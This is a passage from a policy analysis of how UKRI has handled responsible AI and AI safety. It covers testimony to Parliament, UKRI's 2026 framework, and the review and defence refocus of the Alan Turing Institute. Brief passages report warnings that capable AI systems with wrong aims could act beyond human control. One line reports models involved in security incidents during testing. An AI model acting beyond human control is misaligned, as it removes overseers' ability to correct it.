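Walport left UKRI in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made the risks of AI a common political subject. Parliamentary committees questioned both his successors about AI. The session that dealt most closely with responsible AI was Leyser's last appearance before MPs as chief executive, on 17 June 2025.

Allison Gardner, a Labour MP who had worked on ethical standards for AI funding, asked how UKRI made sure that the AI projects it funded were ethical, trustworthy and well governed. She had sat on panels that judged health projects, and had seen some stall after a pilot because nobody had planned how to monitor the system in use. Leyser replied that UKRI asks its reviewers and expert panels to consider ethics in every application, whatever the field (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Professor Dame Ottoline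 Leyser valedictory*, 2025). She said it had also funded national programmes to build ethics into AI research from the start.

Gardner said she meant AI specifically, including bias and the standards applicants would follow. Leyser replied that UKRI could not have "blanket arrangements", because AI in health raises very different problems from AI that sorts groceries. Researchers had to think through their own case, she said, and panels had to judge whether they had done so. Onwurah, who was chairing, asked whether applicants had to declare their use of AI. Leyser said they had to explain their methods, but no rule applied specifically to AI.

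Leyser was right that one set of rules would fit few projects well, but Gardner was asking for less. She said one solution in her earlier work had been to redesign the application form so that it prompted researchers to think about guidelines and what would happen after deployment. Such a prompt leaves the answer to the researcher, so Leyser's objection to blanket rules does not really apply.

On responsibility, Gardner suggested that UKRI should make sure that what it funds can be deployed. Leyser answered that nobody could yet define "deployable", because the definition depends on regulations that did not exist and would differ by sector. In her view, UKRI's part was "way back in the lab", in research on AI whose decisions people can explain, which would make assurance easier later. Gardner agreed that regulation was the underlying difficulty. Neither mentioned alignment or loss of control.

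Four months later, after leaving UKRI, Leyser discussed AI in grant applications at the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Valedictory session with former CEO of UK Research and Innovation* (2025). She said AI was "changing everything" and that people needed to capture the benefits while reducing the risks. She said she would welcome AI that could think of better experiments than the applicants, but that people must decide which research to fund, because research exists to benefit people. When Lord Borwick asked about references that AI systems invent, she said that anyone who signs a piece of work is responsible for checking it and should face sanctions for failing to.

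Chapman has had two long sessions before parliamentary committees. Nobody asked him about AI safety in either, and he did not raise it himself. In February 2026 the MPs asked about a possible AI bubble and about "sovereign AI", a phrase that Leyser had declined to define for them. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI)* (2026), Chapman defined it by listing hardware located in Britain, models to which Britain has guaranteed access, and skilled people with security clearance. All three concern whether Britain has reliable access to AI, not whether the AI is safe.

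In July the peers asked how UKRI would cope with applications written by AI. Chapman expected AI to increase the number of applications, and thought peer review was already unfit for the future. He said in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *UK Research and Innovation* (2026) that UKRI was testing AI as an aid to assessment alongside the normal process, so that it could compare the results before changing anything. He did not propose to leave the decisions to AI. This is a cautious way to introduce AI, and in that sense a responsible one, though Chapman did not use the term "responsible AI".

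His silence on AI safety is weak evidence about his views, because witnesses mostly answer what they are asked and the committees were more interested in budgets. It does show that in about a year in office he had not used either appearance to make AI safety one of UKRI's causes, as he had with economic growth.

### Deane and the commitments for 2031

The most direct statement on AI safety from UKRI's senior leadership came from Charlotte Deane, who is responsible for its AI programme. In her foreword to the February 2026 framework, she wrote that UKRI has a duty to ensure the safe deployment of AI, which would require it to take account of "alignment, environmental impact, malicious use, and appropriate regulation".

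The rest of the framework does not mention alignment or malicious use by name. In the section on responsible and trustworthy AI, one of six priority areas, UKRI promised to support technical research on "assurance, safety, explainability, bias mitigation" as well as social measures. The other topics in that list suggest that "safety" has its broader meaning here. Deane's statement for the launch was about national advantage and UKRI's plans to back research from the laboratory to the market. The launch coincided with an AI summit in India, where the government announced the first Alignment Project grants.

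UKRI set three aims in this area for 2031:

- regulated sectors will be using AI systems that are demonstrably safe, fair and accountable, with help from UKRI's research and assurance tools
- policy, regulation and public trust will have adapted to AI, with better evidence from UKRI-funded studies
- Britain will be a joint leader on global standards for safer and greener AI

The aim for regulated sectors is the easiest to measure, by counting the AI systems that regulators have approved and finding out how many used tools from UKRI-funded research. But UKRI set no target number, so one system in one hospital might be enough. Surveys can measure public trust, but it would be very hard to tell how much of any change was due to UKRI, and trust is a poor target if the systems do not deserve it. Leadership on standards is even vaguer. One could count the British experts who chair international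 committees, but many countries could claim joint leadership.

It will be easier to check whether UKRI has taken the steps it promised towards these aims. For example, it promised to bring researchers, regulators and the users of AI together in single funding programmes. It also promised tools and training to help its AI projects work responsibly, "mandated where appropriate". That goes some way towards what Gardner had asked of Leyser eight months earlier, though how far depends on who decides what is appropriate. Anyone can check this promise by reading UKRI's grant conditions. UKRI said a delivery plan would follow shortly, which would be the natural place for numerical targets.

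### Present harms or future systems

These choices are part of a wider disagreement about which risks should be funded. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the Alignment Project began, DIGIT reported. He said that alignment research was progressing too slowly for the pace of AI development, and that highly capable systems with the wrong aims could act in ways beyond human control. Irving was not criticising UKRI in particular, but if he is right, it matters that Britain's largest research funder has put far more identifiable money into work on courts, hospitals and public attitudes than into alignment.

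Ramchurn justifies his programme by saying that its projects address the "most pressing challenges" society faces from AI, including problems that already exist. Liakata made the same point about language models, which she said organisations were adopting "without forethought for repercussion". An editorial in Nature, published two weeks after UKRI announced Responsible AI UK, went further and urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because such talk distracted from the damage AI was already doing. On this view, preventing a wrongful conviction in the next few years should take priority over preventing a loss of control that may never happen.

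When the UK government announced the alignment grants, it said that without further progress, more powerful models could act in ways that are "difficult to anticipate or control". Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, added that people will not adopt AI that they do not trust. Kedar Pandya, the EPSRC director in charge of the fund behind Responsible AI UK, had said almost the same about responsible AI in 2024. The argument about trust is convenient for ministers who want growth, but it supports alignment and responsible AI research equally, so it does not help anyone choose between them.

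The two sides compete for money less than their arguments suggest. The Alignment Project, including the companies' contributions, costs less than 2% of the £1.6 billion UKRI set aside for AI, so UKRI could match it without closing any of its work on responsible AI. Attention and skilled researchers are harder to share. The objection that advanced risks are speculative has also weakened. Ministers announced the Institute's extra £120 million after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News said the incidents had put governments under pressure to regulate.

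## The Alan Turing Institute: funding, reviews and a new mission

Most UKRI grants pay for a research project or a group of students, but EPSRC's main grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, mostly covers running costs. It pays for executives, lawyers, IT and rent at the British Library, along with some research. The grant gives EPSRC unusual influence over the institute, and since 2025 ministers have had firm views on what it should do.

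### A charity that depends on its funder

EPSRC and five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and UCL) founded the institute in 2015 as an independent charity for data science. It added AI to its remit in 2017 on the government's recommendation. The universities helped to pay its core costs at first, but by 2023 EPSRC was the only founder still doing so.

The Alan Turing Institute had an income of £49.0 million in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). EPSRC provided £20.3 million of this, about two-fifths, and work for the defence and security services brought in another £14.4 million. EPSRC's core funding of £17.8 million almost exactly matched the institute's expected annual operating costs. The institute ran a deficit of £9.2 million, up from £8.8 million the year before, and covered it from reserves. Without EPSRC's funding, it could not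 have continued for long in the same form.

EPSRC has no legal power to run the institute. The trustees set its strategy and appoint its chief executive, and Kedar Pandya of EPSRC sits with them only as an adviser. EPSRC can influence the institute by attaching conditions to its grant, reviewing the results, and choosing not to renew the funding. The trustees must serve the charity's purposes of education and research in data science, so they cannot simply take orders from a funder or a minister. They may decide that a new direction serves those purposes, however, and it is hard for them to decide otherwise when two-fifths of the institute's income is at stake.

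### The 2024 review and the £100 million award

EPSRC reviewed the institute between May and December 2023, when Leyser led UKRI, and published the results in its *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. The six other outside members were two people from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, two academics, the transport department's chief scientific adviser and a representative of the quantum industry. None represented a founding university. The panel had closer ties to EPSRC, whose staff acted as its secretariat, and its adviser was Pandya, the official who would receive its advice.

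The panel judged the institute on the quality of its programme, its strategy for the next five years, its leadership and management, and the value it added to others' existing work. Members read the institute's documents and interviewed more than 60 people, including Gopal Ramchurn of Responsible AI UK. They also considered two audits by UKRI.

The panel thought highly of the science but much less of the organisation. The founding agreement gave every board member a veto, which slowed decisions and left the founding universities with too much influence. The institute's new strategy, Turing 2.0, focused on three "grand challenges": defence and national security, the environment, and health. The panel supported the strategy but could not tell which existing projects would stop. Some academics saw the institute as a competitor for grants, and some officials found it too slow to be useful to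 government.

The financial criticisms were the most awkward for a publicly funded body. Panel members struggled to work out how the institute had used its core funding. UKRI's auditors gave only "limited assurance" about its grants, partly because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. EPSRC was partly to blame for the institute's difficulties, because it had recently been funding the institute one year at a time, which made longer programmes risky.

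The panel nevertheless recommended five more years of core funding, at no less than £15 million a year. It set four conditions: new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. The institute revised its constitution in February 2024, before EPSRC published the report. The revised constitution gave independent trustees at least as many seats as the founders' nominees.

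The Chancellor then announced £100 million, which EPSRC would deliver, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. EPSRC made the award in May 2024. The payments rise from £18 million in 2024–25 to £22 million in 2028–29, and average a third more than the panel's minimum. Jean Innes, who had become chief executive while the review was under way, welcomed it as a source of confidence. The review also criticised the institute's governance, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

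Innes then cut the programme. The institute examined more than 100 projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. She attributed this to the board's new strategy and EPSRC's conditions, and said it did not reflect the quality of the work.

### The technology secretary's demand

The cuts did not satisfy the institute's critics. In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for it to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). That month Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking for a change of focus. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quoted him as writing that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented". Defence had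 been one of three equal challenges under Turing 2.0, but Kyle now wanted the other work to support it.

Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not do more on defence. A group of them raised this in a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They also criticised the institute's governance and working culture. Whether or not Kyle made an explicit threat, he hardly needed to, because EPSRC's grant already provided for a review halfway through and the trustees knew that the technology department oversaw UKRI.

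Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that Innes and Gurr agreed on 15 August to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, meaning technology that Britain controls. Innes resigned on 27 August. UKRI was between chief executives for most of this time, and Chapman started in the role five days after the institute yielded to the government.

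AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute Underperformance Review* reports that the Charity Commission closed its case in March 2026 by issuing regulatory advice, and said it would monitor the institute's governance. The Guardian's *UK’s Leading AI Research Institute Told to Make ‘Significant’ Changes* (2026) reported that the Commission had reminded the board of its legal duties. Regulatory advice is one of the Commission's milder measures, much less serious than a statutory inquiry, but it suggests that the trustees had something to correct.

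### The midterm review of 2026

UKRI announced the results of its midterm review at the start of April 2026, about seven months after Chapman's arrival. It described the review as independent, but *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* did not name the panel and gave the criteria only in outline: whether the institute was delivering the focus, performance and strategic contribution expected of a national institute. Outsiders had much less to judge the verdict by than they had two years earlier, when EPSRC named every panel member and interviewee and published the terms of reference.

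The panel again praised the institute's science, but concluded that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". It made five recommendations:

- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger governance and a more transparent way of setting priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with the institute's main stakeholders, including seats on the board
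- a framework for value for money, agreed with EPSRC

Charlotte Deane, who is responsible for UKRI's AI programme, said UKRI was prepared to make "difficult changes where they are needed in the national interest". UKRI would help the institute write a plan, with measures of success, by September 2026. Independent assessors would then examine the plan.

The institute's leadership changed at the same time. Gurr, who had also been interim chair of the competition regulator since January 2025, left in early April. George Williamson was due to take over as chief executive in May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. Williamson had run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. The institute had chosen him before UKRI published its recommendations, so it was already preparing for the new mission.

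In October Williamson said that the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", including guarding critical systems and spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. In June the United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and he argued that Britain needed some AI it could use without anyone's permission, as Stan reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026). He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, but suggested it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

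The institute had already tried something similar in a six-week project for the government in spring 2025. Its researchers trained a model small enough to run on a laptop to answer health queries, and reported results comparable to those of the best large models of the time. A model for start-ups would have to be useful for a wider range of tasks. In October 2026 the institute advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at a salary of up to £115,000.

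On 30 November 2026 Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that an academic review had found "positive progress". This is better news than the institute had in April 2026, but it does not establish that the institute now provides value for money. The finding also leaves the institute's future funding unsettled. EPSRC's award, which ends in March 2029, includes £43 million for the two years from April 2027. When UKRI promised an assessment of the plan in April 2026, it did not say how the result would affect that money or any later grant.

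### Whose decision it was

There is good evidence that UKRI carried out a decision ministers had already made. Kyle asked for a shift to defence nine months before UKRI recommended one. In September 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, said in a written answer that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver the technology secretary's vision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). When UKRI's recommendations appeared, UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) noted that ministers had been urging the same mission for some time.

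Ministers may also have affected the institute's assessment. In 2024 EPSRC's panel endorsed three challenges, and the institute closed dozens of projects to fit them. Kyle then changed what he wanted, and less than a year later the institute did badly on "strategic alignment", a criterion that depends heavily on whose strategy the institute is expected to follow.

However, UKRI knew that the institute had problems before Kyle became a minister. EPSRC wrote the midterm review into the grant in May 2024. Its panel had already found weak financial oversight and an unclear purpose, and UKRI's auditors had said in 2023 that the institute needed better external advice. Four of the five recommendations of 2026 follow from those earlier complaints and have little to do with defence.

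A panel free of political pressure might also have chosen defence, because the institute already earned more from defence and security work than from any other source except EPSRC. But UKRI's announcement does not compare defence with health or the environment as the single mission, and without that comparison it is hard to believe that the choice was open. UKRI probably decided for itself that the institute was unfocused and poor value, then took the choice of focus from ministers. This does not breach the Haldane principle, which covers only individual proposals, but it is in tension with ministers' repeated statements that the institute is independent.

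### Whether to keep the institute

Part of the case for closing the institute is that its money could fund other research. EPSRC's £100 million for the institute is more than the £80 million it gave to all nine of its AI hubs combined, and the hubs had to compete for their funding. Some people the 2024 panel interviewed thought that a single university could have done much of the institute's research. If the institute's new mission means it will work mainly on security and defence, it is also fair to ask why a civil research funder should pay for it when the Ministry of Defence has its own laboratory.

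Its defenders can cite work that would be hard to do elsewhere. The institute is working with the air traffic service NATS and the University of Exeter on an AI system to control a section of airspace, beginning with trials alongside human controllers. The institute can also handle secret or sensitive data, and the 2024 panel thought that no university and few companies could match its team of research engineers. Several foreign and industrial partners valued being able to reach academics across Britain through one organisation.

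In 2024–25 the institute also received £31 million on top of EPSRC's core funding, or about £1.75 for every pound of that funding. Only about £12 million of this remains after excluding other research council grants and the defence partnership, which is also largely public money.

On balance, reform looks more sensible than closure while EPSRC's grant still has more than two years to run. Closing the institute would break up its engineering team and its security partnerships, and neither could be rebuilt quickly. The case for reform will be weaker in 2029 if Williamson's plan has not produced results.

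### Health, environment, ethics and safety

Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reports that after Innes resigned, the institute's leaders told staff that health and environmental work might continue with non-government funding, and later that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. Health and environmental work have since had different outcomes.

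Environmental forecasting has survived, partly because the institute can present it as a national capability. In October 2025 the institute promised "sovereign capability" in predicting weather, oceans and sea ice, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). One success in this area is Aardvark, a forecasting system that runs on a desktop computer and is about as accurate worldwide as the American weather service's main model. Researchers at Cambridge developed it with the institute's support, so both supporters and opponents of closing the institute can cite it as evidence.

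Health has a less certain place in the institute's work. The main health project builds digital copies of patients' hearts to help doctors choose treatments, and by 2025 the team had tested its automated method on data from more than 55,000 people. Health was still in the programme in October 2025. A year later, the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* listed its mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. The list omitted health, which had been one of the three grand challenges, but the standard wording of a job advertisement is weak evidence that the institute has dropped it.

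Work on ethics and public policy has declined the most. The institute published guidance on AI ethics in 2019 that a dozen government departments put into practice, and the 2024 panel wanted it to do more to promote responsible AI. Instead, the money it had set aside for safe and ethical AI fell from £0.8 million to £0.6 million the following year. Its leaders allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. By September 2025 both directors of the public policy programme had left and, according to Parallel Parliament, a peer had asked the government about its possible closure. The institute said it would keep a policy team that responded to demand.

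The institute's continuing safety work is mainly security research. It helped to found the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership with government and industry, and is developing defences for power grids, water stations and transport networks. One tool, Smoke and Mirrors, imitates an industrial control system to draw attacks from malicious software and show how that software works. This research protects people from hostile users of technology. It does not address the risk of losing control of AI, which Williamson seems unlikely to make a priority. He said in October that he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some in the industry quote for the risk of human extinction.
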